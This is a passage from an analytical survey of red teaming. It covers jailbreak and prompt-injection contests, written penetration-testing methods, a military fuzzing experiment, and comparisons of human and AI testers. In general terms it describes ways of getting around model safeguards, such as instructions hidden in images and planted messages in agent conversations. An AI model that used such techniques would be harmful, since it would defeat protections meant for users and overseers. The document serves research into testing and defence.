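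### How the rules shape what people find

HackAPrompt's organisers chose a fixed phrase as the target because a program could check for it and because printing it harmed nobody. The choice also created problems that existed only in the contest. ChatGPT would often print the phrase and then keep writing, which didn't count. One team solved this by making its input so long that the model had room for only a very short reply, a method that would have been of little use to an attacker who wanted dangerous information.

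Scoring also directed players' effort. Players got more points for harder challenges and shorter prompts, and double points for beating ChatGPT. In the organisers' example, a prompt of 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) that beat ChatGPT on a challenge of difficulty 3 earned 2 × 3 × (10,000 − 500) = 57,000 points. Players aimed 276,506 practice prompts at ChatGPT, 227,801 at a third model that had its own $2,000 prize, and only 55,854 at GPT-3. The organisers had expected most people to attack GPT-3, the default choice.

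At DEF CON in 2023, the organisers gave players a list of harms, and players spent more time on some than others. They held 2,350 conversations about the hidden credit card number, the task most like a CTF, but only 191 about showing that a model treated a minority group inconsistently, which required comparing its responses for two groups. According to ITPro Today, graders accepted 76% of the submissions showing faulty maths. These were real failures, but an ordinary user might have come across them without trying to attack the model.

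Open-ended instructions also leave gaps. Ganguli and colleagues gave their crowdworkers a few example topics and otherwise relied on the workers' creativity. They saw no attempts to get harmful code, even though the models had been trained partly on code. Anthropic's staff also found a type of role-play attack that worked but did not appear in the workers' data. A longer list of harms might have prompted the workers to try code, but it might also have discouraged them from thinking of harms that weren't on it.

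A fifty-minute limit favours tricks that a player already knows and failures that show up quickly. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, by one of the DEF CON organisers, also recommends limiting the number of turns in a conversation for the easier tasks. A player with one turn needs a new idea for each attempt, whereas a player with twelve can keep pushing the same idea. However, that rule would hide failures that appear only in long conversations.

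Contest prizes can reward different behaviour. Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest paid for the number of successes, for speed and for being the first to break a model. Rewarding the number of successes encourages people to reuse an attack that works, while rewarding the first break gives them a reason to work on a model that has held out. Gray Swan's small contest for DEF CON in 2025 instead gave four $250 prizes for the attacks its judges found most interesting. Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025 required players to get through eight levels of questions about chemical, biological and other weapons. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* explains that Anthropic wanted a universal jailbreak, as in its bounty programmes.

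CSET (2024), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that in 2024 DEF CON's organisers stopped asking for one-off prompts against several models and had participants report flaws in a single model. According to a winner's account, also published by CSET, the flaws had to be missing from the model card, a summary of what the model is supposed to do. This is closer to a professional tester's job, since participants had to work out what the model was for before they could call anything a flaw.

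Players may also know things that a real attacker would have to guess or find out. In Gray Swan's late-2025 contest, they could read the conversation they were planting text in, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on how vulnerable the agents are to a single planted message. Their experiment also left out the separate filters that many companies put around a model.

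### Who enters

The DEF CON organisers wanted newcomers, and SeedAI, one of the groups that ran the contest, flew in 220 students from 18 states. Michigan Public (2023) reported on David Karnowski, a community college student who went to the conference for the AI challenge. Carlos Moreno used his session to see how students in Oklahoma, his home state, could use chatbots to navigate conflicts over how history is taught. Inviting people from varied backgrounds made grading harder. At a trial event at Howard University, one of the organisers couldn't judge several submissions because he lacked the cultural background.

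Other organisers have set very different entry requirements. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a US exercise in late 2024 that was open to any resident aged 18 or over and drew 457 participants. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic invited 405 people to test a new safeguard, most of whom had jailbroken models before. When the public fails to break a model, the result is reassuring about casual misuse but is little evidence that the model would withstand experts. An expert's success doesn't show whether an ordinary user could break it too.

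Even an open contest attracts people with free time who enjoy this sort of puzzle, so it can't show how common the talent is in the population. The online chat group for Gray Swan's community grew to about 15,000 members. Fredrikson says it would have shrunk without a lot of work by the company, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to test the strongest models. If he is right, the hardest contests increasingly measure a small group of specialists.

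### What others can learn from the results

The early organisers published nearly everything. Ganguli and colleagues released their workers' attacks after filtering out possible personal information. Schulhoff and colleagues released HackAPrompt's prompts, arguing that plenty of jailbreaks were already online and that their data contained nothing harmful. That dataset includes more than half a million failed practice prompts, which the screenshots on Twitter left out. But the practice prompts are anonymous, so a reader can't follow one player from first mistake to first success. A beginner would probably learn more from the top three teams' statements about their strategies.

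Later organisers have been more careful about what they publish. Zou and colleagues kept the attacks from the spring 2025 contest private, partly to prevent misuse and partly to stop developers from training models to resist those particular attacks. After the late-2025 contest, Gray Swan published its test environment, a list of general strategies and 95 successful attacks. It shared the full set with government institutes in Britain and the United States, and gave each developer the attacks on its own model.

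The 95 public attacks all worked on Qwen, a model that anyone can download, and on none of the closed commercial models. That makes them fairly safe to release, but a newcomer who studies them will learn methods that fail against the best-defended systems. When Dziemian and colleagues tried the contest's successful attacks on other models, none of those that had broken Qwen worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while the 44 that had broken Opus worked on every other model between 44% and 81% of the time.

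Beginners can also start in Gray Swan's relaunched Arena, which has easier challenges that stay open between contests and offers training certificates. The company invites its best players to join paid work for clients. It also runs private contests for AI developers, sometimes on models without their usual safeguards, and participants sign nondisclosure agreements.

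## Written methods and a field experiment in dividing the work

Gray Swan offers practice challenges and certificates on the assumption that a company can teach at least part of the craft to strangers. Security testers first tried to write the craft down in the early 1970s, a few years after they began breaking into time-sharing systems, and universities still teach the resulting method. In 2019 a military experiment tested a newer way of organising this work, and AI developers have since begun writing their own guides.

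### The flaw hypothesis methodology

The System Development Corporation, an American software company, tested its clients' computers by attacking them. Clark Weissman and Richard Linde described its procedure in 1973 and 1975. The name, flaw hypothesis methodology, reflects its main rule: testers write down a suspected flaw, as a scientist writes down a hypothesis, before they try to confirm it. Weissman (1995), in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*, divides the work into four stages. Applied to the library's booking app, they would go roughly like this:

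1. In flaw generation, the team studies the app and meets to suggest ways it might fail. Each suggestion goes on its own sheet, with estimates of how likely the flaw is, how much damage it could do and how long it would take to check. One sheet might read "the app checks the two-hour limit only when a member makes a new booking".
2. In flaw confirmation, testers take the most promising sheets and check them, mostly by reading code and documents. They try an attack on the running app only if reading doesn't settle the matter, because live tests take longer to prepare.
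3. In flaw generalisation, the team asks what caused a confirmed flaw and where else the same cause might operate. If extending a booking skips the limit, then moving a booking to another room might skip it too.
4. In flaw elimination, the team recommends a repair, or some other precaution if the owner can't make one.

None of the six steps that Votipka and colleagues drew from interviews corresponds to generalisation. In Weissman's example of generalisation, testers traced a simple coding error to a shared piece of code and then found the same error wherever programmers had used that code.

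Weissman also lists ten places to look for ideas, and a beginner can use the list on the first day. The most obvious is the record of flaws in similar systems. Another is any point where two parts of a system meet, because managers seldom make anyone responsible for it. Manuals are useful too, since they often forbid something without explaining what happens if a user does it anyway.

Past flaws were harder for a beginner to use, because companies and governments kept many of them secret. In 1976 the National Bureau of Standards, a US government agency, published a handbook to stop the same flaws recurring in operating systems. The handbook left out many details because it was written under instructions not to increase the number of people who knew enough to break in.

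According to Weissman, four people who spend six months on a weakly protected system will write about 1,000 sheets, check the best 400 and confirm 50 to 100 flaws, or one for every four to eight sheets checked. He recommends moving people to other work after about six months because the job wears them out. These figures come from his own experience with a method he advocates, and he does not compare his results with those of teams that worked without it.

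Weissman also thought that chasing a planted file wasted time that testers could have spent finding more flaws. In the early 1980s a government agency challenged a team to read a dummy file on a system the agency considered well protected. The team controlled the operating system within an hour, but a mistake in its own code set off a runaway printing job, and the agency stopped the exercise. A CTF has this kind of goal, though a contest needs some way to pick a winner. Like Weissman, UC Davis (2025) teaches that the value of a penetration study comes from its documentation and conclusions, not from whether the break-in worked. UC Davis' *Lecture 23* (2026) still covered the method.

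Some early evidence that newcomers could use the method comes from a graduate class at the University of Michigan. *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, by Hebbard, Grosso and colleagues, describes how twelve students with no formal experience of breaking into systems used the written guidelines to attack the university's main computer. In one semester they found several ways to take complete control of it, and they were finding flaws at an increasing rate when the semester ended.

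The students also had a lot of help. All of them had used the system for several years and had taken a course in operating system design. The staff who ran it gave them lectures, internal documents and the code. The students concluded that understanding how the system worked was far more useful than studying all the code. Once they realised that a single area of memory controlled every user's privileges, they could ignore any code that an attacker could reach only after gaining those privileges. The guidelines recommended mapping such dependencies, but the students said they had at first worked them out without setting out to. No second class attacked the same system without the guidelines, so it is unclear how much the guidelines helped.

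In *Teaching Security Engineering Principles*, Irvine and Levin describe a course at the Naval Postgraduate School in 2001 that used the method for its practical work. Each student became the team's expert on one component and explained it to the others, and the team then suggested flaws without criticising one another's ideas. Irvine and Levin did not think the written method could replace apprenticeship. They compared security engineering to jazz, in which a student who has studied only theory can't improvise, and one who plays without absorbing the theory is a mere mechanic. They also warned that following the method would not guarantee finding every flaw.

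Other researchers hoped to rely on software instead. *Security Test and Evaluation Tools* (Hollingworth, Glaseman and Hopwood, 1974) called manual penetration testing primitive and proposed tools to help. Two decades later, Weissman reported that automated tools had failed at finding flaws, which was the part of the job that took the most thought. Tools that searched for known patterns also had to be rewritten for each new programming language or operating system, which was expensive.

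### An experiment at US Cyber Command

Fuzzing is a form of automation that did catch on. A fuzzer is software that feeds a program huge numbers of odd or damaged inputs and records which ones make it crash. A crash usually means the program contains a mistake, which an attacker may be able to exploit. The fuzzer does the searching, but a person often has to first write a harness, a small piece of code that delivers the fuzzer's inputs to the right part of the program. For a music player, the harness might pass each damaged file to the code that decodes songs.

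*The Industrial Age of Hacking*, by researchers from the US armed forces and the NSA, proposes a way to divide this work among three levels of hacker:

- An apprentice can run standard fuzzing tools on programs that need little preparation.
- A journeyman can also alter a program so that the tools work on it.
- A master can build or modify tools for the most difficult programs.

When a program clearly needs a lot of time, apprentices must give up on it, write down what they learned and what stopped them, and put it in a queue for the journeymen. Everyone also leaves a program alone while the fuzzer is running on it, because the fuzzer may find what they would have looked for. The researchers call this a breadth-first strategy, in contrast to the more usual depth-first strategy of choosing an important program and staying with it.

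The paper suggests choosing targets by their estimated profit, P = (L × V) − (T × S), where L is the likelihood of success, V is the value of success, T is the time needed and S is the skill level required. Suppose an easy program offers a 30% chance of finding a bug worth 10 points and needs two hours at skill level 1. Its profit is 0.3 × 10 − 2 × 1 = 1. A harder program with a 50% chance of a bug worth 40 points, needing 20 hours at skill level 3, has a profit of 0.5 × 40 − 20 × 3 = −40. Using the formula requires leaders to state their assumptions, but the values in this example are invented, and a leader would also have to guess most of the numbers.

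In November 2019, twelve volunteers from US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations on computer networks, tried both strategies. Of the 15 people who had applied, eight had less than a year of hacking experience. The researchers formed two teams of six with similar experience and gave them a day of training and tests. Team A then worked depth-first for four days while Team B worked breadth-first, and then the teams swapped strategies for another four days.

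All the programs came from a four-year-old version of OpenWrt, a free operating system used mainly on routers. Under the depth-first strategy, a team had two programs, both of which accept network connections by default. Under the breadth-first strategy, a team could choose from about 1,000 others, and its leader encouraged members to pick ones they could deal with in two hours. Because fuzzing involves chance, the researchers later ran every harness three times, for 24 hours each time.

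| Team and strategy | Week | Harnesses written | Distinct bugs found in each of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A, depth-first | First | 8 | 3, 2, 3 |
| Team A, breadth-first | Second | 42 | 31, 23, 40 |
| Team B, breadth-first | First | 61 | 42, 49, 40 |
| Team B, depth-first | Second | 12 | 4, 4, 4 |

With the breadth-first strategy, the two teams together built about five times as many harnesses and found about eleven times as many bugs. Practice can't explain this, because Team B did much better in its first week than in its second.

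The researchers had decided to accept only p-values below 0.020. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the strategies were equally good.) The separate comparisons missed this threshold, with values of 0.032 to 0.038, but combining both teams' results gave 0.002. These values are consistent with counting each fuzzing run as a separate result. If the researchers did that, the 0.002 is fairly strong evidence that the difference wasn't luck in the fuzzing, but weak evidence of how other people would perform, because there were only two teams. The large improvement in both teams, which tried the strategies in opposite orders, is more convincing.

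The researchers agree that a team with a thousand programs to choose from has more bugs to find, and easier ones. But they argue that this imbalance reflects real life, because both sets of programs came from the same real system and committing to one difficult program is a poor way to find bugs.

That answer is good for an attacker who will take any way in, or for a company that has to secure a whole device, but poor for a client who wants to know whether one login service is safe. A single bug in a program that strangers can reach by default might also matter more than dozens in programs that few people install. The breadth-first teams found more varied bugs and more that looked relevant to security, but the researchers did not rate how serious the bugs were.

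The experiment also changed several things at once. Breadth-first teams had more programs, more freedom to choose among them, and instructions to give up early and leave notes. Any of these might have produced most of the improvement. The researchers also didn't compare a team that used the three roles with one that didn't. A cleaner test would offer both teams the same thousand programs and tell only one team to give up early.

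Two of the investigators led the teams and favoured the breadth-first strategy, which is another weakness, though they said they had tried to limit their bias. Less encouragement during the depth-first week is unlikely to explain an elevenfold difference in bugs, but the leaders' attitudes could easily have influenced the survey answers. Participants reported less frustration and doubt when working breadth-first, and all twelve thought that strategy made it easier for a novice to contribute.

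To see whether individuals became more skilled, the researchers gave everyone an hour-long test at the beginning, middle and end. Each test had five new programs, and participants scored a point for every working harness, every bug they found and every bug they could reproduce. Scores did not change significantly. The p-value was 0.02024 for all twelve people together, just above the significance threshold, and above 0.1 for each team separately. All twelve said they had learned something, and they may be right, since a study of twelve people over eight working days could miss real learning. Still, the teams' output rose far more clearly than their members' skill. A good procedure can help people use the skill they already have without making them much better.

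The strategy also changed how people could learn from one another. When the researchers paired a novice with an expert, the expert often spent more time teaching than hacking. Under the breadth-first strategy, novices left notes that more experienced people could read later. Team A produced 588 notes, files and messages working breadth-first and 151 working depth-first, and Team B produced 387 and 177. Early red teamers of language models rarely kept such records. Participants also felt less like part of a team when working breadth-first. If Lave and Wenger are right about apprenticeship, working this way could slow a novice's progress over several years, even if it helps the team in the short term.

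In an earlier pilot study, colleagues sometimes lost several hours because they couldn't get a harness running from its author's notes. The researchers then required hackers to hand over a packaged copy of the program with everything it needed to run, which greatly reduced the problem. The package included steps that an author might have forgotten to mention, so it passed on some relational tacit knowledge without anyone having to notice it.

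### Written aids for testing AI

AI testers now have plenty of written guidance. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against computer systems, and ATLAS, its counterpart for AI. OWASP, a non-profit that promotes software security, publishes top-ten lists of risks for applications built on language models. NIST, the successor to the National Bureau of Standards, has a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Microsoft and the data company Scale AI have described how their own red teams work. Each of these settles part of the job in advance, such as the vocabulary, the steps, the scoring or the range of problems to cover.

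| Aid | What it settles | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK and ATLAS | Names for known techniques and the stages of an attack | Which techniques suit this system, and how to combine them |
| OWASP's top-ten lists | A minimum set of risks to cover | How to test for each risk, and what the list has missed |
| NIST's taxonomy | Terms for an attacker's goals, knowledge and access | Nearly all the practical work |
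| Microsoft's scheme | What a description of a finding should include | Which harms to look for, and how |
| Open testing tools | Repetitive steps, and sometimes scoring | What to try, and whether to believe the score |
| Courses and certificates | A syllabus and a pass mark | How to approach a system unlike those in the course |
| Scale AI's procedure | Categories of attack and rules for scoring | How much an answer would really help someone cause harm |

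A shared vocabulary lets testers compare incidents described by different people. MITRE (2026) used ATLAS to map attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and identified techniques that attackers depended on, where a defence would do the most good. The technology consultancy Thoughtworks argues in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) that teams without a common vocabulary often overlook risks or treat them as boxes to tick, whereas critics of taxonomies usually blame the taxonomy for box-ticking.

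The catalogue is growing quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques as of September, and introduces a label for the strength of the evidence behind each, so that testers can tell whether a technique has worked only in research. In May 2026, MITRE (2026) described a project that had contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and 20 case studies. EC-Council, which sells security certificates, later counted 170 techniques, probably including sub-techniques. Nobody could try them all on every product, so testers need more judgement to choose among them as the list grows.

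Anthropic's security staff found a gap in the older catalogue. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking. All 13,873 actions they recorded fitted a category in ATT&CK. This doesn't show that ATT&CK's coverage is complete, because they had selected accounts with enough detail to map onto the framework, which made a good fit likely.

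The categories also failed to identify the most dangerous attacker, a group whose espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group used 30 techniques, but so did several attackers whom Anthropic rated low-risk. Unlike them, it had built a system in which an AI agent chained the techniques together and decided what to do next, and ATT&CK had no entry for this. The risk scores were Anthropic's own, but the problem would remain under different scores, because a list of techniques doesn't show how an attacker connects them.

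MITRE revises ATT&CK over time. In April 2026 it split the category "defense evasion" into one for hiding from security systems and another for disabling them, according to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026). The old category was the largest in Guru's data, covering 84% of the accounts. The new ones are more precise, but anyone who wants to compare 2025 with 2027 will have to reclassify the older cases.

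*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme for recording findings that Microsoft's red team developed while testing more than 100 products. The team records each finding under five headings: the system, the person the tester was imitating, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. It uses names from ATT&CK and ATLAS where it can. The person may be a scammer or an ordinary user who means no harm, which reminds testers to consider ordinary users, whom attack-minded testing tends to miss.

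Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting with a possible impact, working backwards to how someone might cause it, and trying simple methods first. Many academic attacks use detailed mathematical information about a model's internals, which commercial systems usually don't reveal, and real attackers often succeed without it. In one test, a model that read both text and pictures usually refused illegal requests in writing but often complied when the instructions appeared in an image. The five headings make this result easy to report, but someone still had to think of putting the instructions in an image.

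Their distinction between red teaming and benchmarking matters for codification because a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, can measure only harms that somebody has already defined. When models became more persuasive, Microsoft's testers had no suitable benchmark for automated fraud, so they connected a model to speech software to see whether it could run a convincing scam by voice. Once testers have explored a new harm like this, they can write a standard test for it.

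Open tools save testers from repetitive work. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Vulnerability Analysis* gives the example of checking a computer's 65,535 numbered network ports, through which programs can communicate. Checking them all by hand would take far too long. Microsoft's open-source tool PyRIT serves a similar purpose in AI testing, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say it helps them find problems faster and cover more risks. But a tool's standard tests, like a reused collection of prompts, carry over their makers' ideas about what to try.

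A certificate mainly helps an employer who can't judge a tester directly. An exam can check that a candidate knows the vocabulary or, much like a CTF, that they can break a prepared system in a fixed time. It is harder to check whether they would notice a problem the examiner hadn't planned. To show that a certificate identifies better testers, its issuer could give holders and non-holders the same unfamiliar system and publish what each group found.

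Scale AI's procedure gives the most detail on scoring. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) sort attacks into eight kinds of capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Graders score the request before they read the answer, because a harmless answer can make a suspicious request look innocent and a dangerous answer can make the request look worse. They then judge how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm by asking what the user would still have to supply.

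The two scores together determine how serious a finding is. If a model writes a working program that scans for security holes, the finding is of medium severity when the user asked for help checking their own code, and critical when the user named a target. Graders consider the whole conversation, so that nobody can get a dangerous program past them in harmless-looking pieces. They also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure, because a simple attack success rate would reward a model that refused everything. To test for such refusals, they write four versions of a request on the same topic and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

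In September 2026 Scale AI ran 1,849 prompts on six models. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, did worst, giving harmful answers to 44% of them. The closed models were all below 16%, and the best two were below 1%. The comparison is fair in that every model received the same prompts. But each test was a single exchange judged by an AI model, whereas Oathout and colleagues recommend testing models as coding agents and having experts examine what they build. Scale AI sells red teaming, so it also benefits commercially from the difference between its simpler published test and its full procedure. Even under the full procedure, two experts could disagree about how much work an answer had saved an attacker.

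### The dispute over codification

Supporters of codification believe it spreads skill and makes results comparable. The Michigan students and the Cyber Command apprentices lend this view some support, since both groups had little experience but used written guidance to find real flaws. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that frameworks such as ATT&CK could structure and automate a large part of what people now call AI red teaming. It reserves the term for a broader critical examination of the whole project, which might begin by asking whether a problem needs AI at all.

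Critics fear that a written list keeps testers repeating old attacks. Ren and colleagues warn that taxonomies can turn from flexible guides into rigid scripts, and some of the testers they interviewed just worked through checklists from their managers. Their example of a manager who tells testers to avoid known attacks is less persuasive, because that manager is using the list to rule attacks out, which is nearly the opposite of following it.

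Testers also may not follow written methods closely. Happe and Cito cite a 2019 study in which van den Hout reviewed several penetration testing methods and found only one in wide use. Testers did not adopt even that method's recommendations for a structured approach. If testers ignore a method, it will neither narrow their thinking nor make their results comparable.

The two sides often have different kinds of document in mind. The flaw hypothesis methodology gives testers a way to come up with suspicions, and it has outlasted the machines it was designed for. A top-ten list records suspicions that other people have already confirmed. Because the list is specific, it helps a beginner more at first but goes out of date faster. In generalisation, Weissman's third stage, testers connect the two by treating each known flaw as a source of new hypotheses. A team that uses the methodology but skips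 this stage to save time will probably find no more than it would have with a checklist.

Even with an updated list, a tester can't use the same test both to compare models and to find new kinds of failure. To find out whether this year's model is safer than last year's, the tester has to run the same test on both. By then attackers may be using different methods, and the developer may have trained the new model to pass. To find new kinds of failure, the tester has to change the test, and the scores are no longer comparable. A company that wants to do both needs a fixed test and an open search, and should report the results separately.

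The fixed test is easier to defend in a budget meeting because it produces a number every time, while a month of open searching may produce nothing. Managers can choose between them less arbitrarily by recording how many of the serious flaws found in each open search the fixed test would have missed. If it would have missed eight out of ten, its list is badly out of date. If it would have missed none for several searches in a row, either the list is very good or the searchers have started using it as their guide.

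## Controlled comparisons of human and automated testers

AI agents can now do much of the work of carrying out a written method. A few research groups and companies have given agents and human testers the same tasks to see how much of the craft can be automated.

Whether human or automated testers do better depends on what a comparison measures. Speed is how long a tester takes to reach a given result, coverage is the share of existing flaws the tester finds, and novelty is whether other testers had missed those flaws. Suppose a library's booking app has ten flaws. A program finds six in an hour, and a person finds four in a week. The program is faster and covers more. But if a free scanner would have reported all six flaws the program found, and nobody else would have noticed two of the flaws the person found, the library may have more reason to hire the person.

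### How an automated tester works

Most automated red teaming of AI models repeats four steps: propose, try, judge and revise. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its chatbot ever discourages people who need a doctor from seeing one. One language model proposes a hundred messages that patients might send. A program tries them on the chatbot, and another model judges how harmful each reply is. The first model then revises the messages that got the most harmful replies, and the loop starts again.

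People still have to choose which harm to test for, because a program that searches for discouraging replies won't detect that the chatbot also gives out patients' phone numbers. They also have to write the scoring rule. If the rule counts any advice to rest at home as harmful, the loop will soon collect sensible replies about colds.

Someone then has to check the judge. Suppose the chatbot gives 10,000 replies, 20 of which are harmful. If the judge catches all 20 but wrongly flags 2% of the others, it will flag about 220 replies, only one in eleven of them harmful.

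Findings in software are often easier to check. XBOW, which makes an automated penetration tester, describes its "validators" in *The Road to Top 1*. If the system reports that it can make a website run an outsider's code, a validator opens the site in a browser to see whether the code runs. Some validators use a language model, but Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads the work, prefers fixed checks. In NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, he gives reasons "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability". The hospital has no fixed check for bad advice, so a doctor would have to read a sample of the replies, including some that the judge passed.

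### Ten professionals and an agent on one network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten professionals $2,000 each to attack a university's live computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines. Each professional worked for about ten hours. The researchers then had six existing agents and two versions of their own agent, ARTEMIS, attack the same network. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model keeps a task list and gives jobs to several sub-agents at once. A separate module tries to reproduce each finding before ARTEMIS submits it.

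A tester's score was the total of the complexity and severity scores for all their valid findings. Severity ranged from 1 point for a minor observation to 8 for a critical flaw. Complexity was a score for how hard the flaw was to detect plus a score for how hard it was to exploit. If a tester confirmed a flaw without exploiting it, 20% of the exploitation score was subtracted instead of the full score being added. For a critical flaw rated 3 for detection and 4 for exploitation, a tester who exploited it would get 3 + 4 + 8 = 15 points, and one who only confirmed it would get 3 − (0.2 × 4) + 8 = 10.2.

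| Tester | Valid findings | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 of 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 9 of 11 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 of 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, a simpler research agent, with GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second overall and beat nine of the ten professionals. Its designers also wrote the scoring rule, which rewards complexity more than a client normally would. The system would still have come second on severity alone, and third on complexity or the number of valid findings.

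GPT-5 did much better on the network with ARTEMIS than with CyAgent or with Codex, which stopped after less than 20 minutes. But when Lin and colleagues tested ARTEMIS and CyAgent on Cybench, a collection of CTF challenges, GPT-5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, too small a difference to mean much. A CTF challenge usually involves a single machine. On a network of thousands, an agent also has to keep track of what it has seen and decide where to go next, which ARTEMIS was built to do.

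The paper's summary compares ARTEMIS at $18 an hour with a professional at $60. The $18 version, which used GPT-5, beat only half the professionals. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. Both ARTEMIS figures cover only model usage fees, although a member of the research team also watched every agent throughout its run, ready to stop it.

ARTEMIS and the professionals missed different vulnerabilities. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of Windows machines through a graphical remote-control page. ARTEMIS couldn't operate a graphical page, so it reported some minor faults in the same product and moved on. However, when modern browsers wouldn't open an older server's outdated control page, all the professionals gave up, while both versions of ARTEMIS reached the page from the command line and broke in.

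Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that people had found but ARTEMIS had missed, and it found each at least once. Lin and colleagues concluded that ARTEMIS had more trouble recognising where a flaw might be than exploiting it. Human beginners have the same trouble. Most of those Mattei and colleagues watched made no progress until a hint named the kind of flaw.

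Ten hours is short for a job that usually takes one to two weeks. The university's staff also knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. With ten people, the researchers couldn't test whether the differences were statistically significant. The models date from 2025, and newer ones are better at using graphical pages.

### XBOW's record and the models of 2026

In 2024 XBOW ran a more tightly controlled test of its own product. Security firms wrote 104 challenges, each with a flag. The challenges were new so that no model could have seen the answers in training. XBOW gave five professional testers 40 hours to solve as many as they could. The most senior tester solved 85%, and the next best solved 59%. XBOW's system also solved 85%, in 28 minutes. The senior tester did better on the hardest challenges, and the system did better on the others.

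The difference in speed is huge, even though the system can work on many targets at once and so may have used far more than 28 minutes of computing time. The test can't measure novelty, and it is weaker evidence about coverage of real systems because every challenge contained a flaw that a tester had thought of.

XBOW then entered its system in bug bounty programmes, and in 2025 it reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard. This was not a controlled comparison, because a company with its own computing infrastructure was competing against individuals, many of whom hunt in their spare time. HackerOne's *What We’ve Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* announced plans to rank companies and individuals separately.

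XBOW's breakdown of its nearly 1,060 reports is more informative than its rank. Companies had fixed 130 of the flaws and accepted another 303 as real. They had marked 208 reports as duplicates and 209 as "informative". Another 36 were closed as not applicable, mostly by XBOW's own staff. Companies had therefore accepted 433 of the 886 reports with a decision, or 49%, which doesn't fit XBOW's statement that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners". XBOW's security team had reviewed every report before sending it, as HackerOne's rules require.

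The duplicates give a rough measure of how many of XBOW's findings were new. If every duplicate described a real flaw, XBOW found 641 real flaws, about a third of which someone else had already reported.

Models have improved a great deal since then. By July 2026, their hacking skills were exceeding what the standard tests could measure (Constantin, 2026, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*). In October, XBOW's researchers used a public OpenAI model to combine three flaws in Chrome into an attack that could run code on a Windows computer. The work took six days (The Hacker News, 2026, *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model*), and Google has since fixed the flaws. People and the model worked together, so the result doesn't show what either would have done alone.

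The best evidence that automated testers can find new flaws is one that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found in the operating system OpenBSD. *AI Pentesting Agents* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the flaw was 27 years old. OpenBSD's developers are known for checking their code carefully, so many skilled people had probably read that code and either missed the flaw or kept quiet about it. A team of experts with the same budget might have found it too, but nobody ran that comparison.

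New tests can still be hard for models. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* reports results from November 2026 on 100 private web targets. To solve a target, an agent had to complete all four stages of an attack. The best model, Claude Opus 5, solved 22, but the results do not include Anthropic's strongest models. BB Arena gives no human score, so 22 could be poor or excellent compared with human testers. It also sells practice targets for training AI, which gives it a reason to show that models have plenty left to learn.

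Many security teams remain sceptical of automated testing. In a survey by Cobalt, a penetration testing company, the share of organisations that relied on AI automation alone had fallen by 20 percentage points (Muncaster, 2026, *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%*). More than three-quarters of security professionals said their AI scanners had missed critical flaws (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Less than one in ten of cybersecurity pros trust AI testing tools*). Human testers also miss critical flaws, but a survey about scanners doesn't measure how often.

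### Automated attacks on AI models

Perez and colleagues pioneered the use of language models to attack other language models in 2022. The largest comparison with human attackers comes from Crucible, a website where players try to get protected information out of AI systems. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), Mulla, Dawson and colleagues at Dreadnode, the security company that runs the site, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges. Players eventually solved a challenge 69.5% of the time when they used some automation and 47.6% of the time when they worked only by hand.

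Players chose their own method, so this was not an experiment, and people who can automate an attack may be better attackers anyway. The choice of challenge doesn't explain the gap, because players who automated their attacks had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, although some of those comparisons involve only a few people.

The way the researchers labelled sessions is a bigger problem. They couldn't see whether a player was using a program, so they started with a rule of thumb that sessions with ten or fewer requests were manual and those with more than 1,000 were automated. They used other signs to classify the sessions in between. They therefore counted someone who got bored and quit after three tries as a manual failure.

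Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of working, 8 attempts would succeed about 4% of the time and 472 about 91%. So automation's advantage could come mostly from making more attempts. That is still useful, since few people would keep trying as long as the program that failed 613 times before it got the answer.

Successful manual attacks were about five times as fast as automated ones. But people who expect to solve a challenge in a few minutes have no reason to write a program for it, so they solved most of the easy challenges by hand.

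Mulla and colleagues recommend that people come up with the ideas and programs try the variations. The advice is sensible, but their figures don't directly support it. Players who used only automation on a challenge solved it 76.9% of the time, while those who mixed automated and manual sessions solved it 63.1% of the time. Perhaps players mixed methods mainly on challenges they had already failed to solve.

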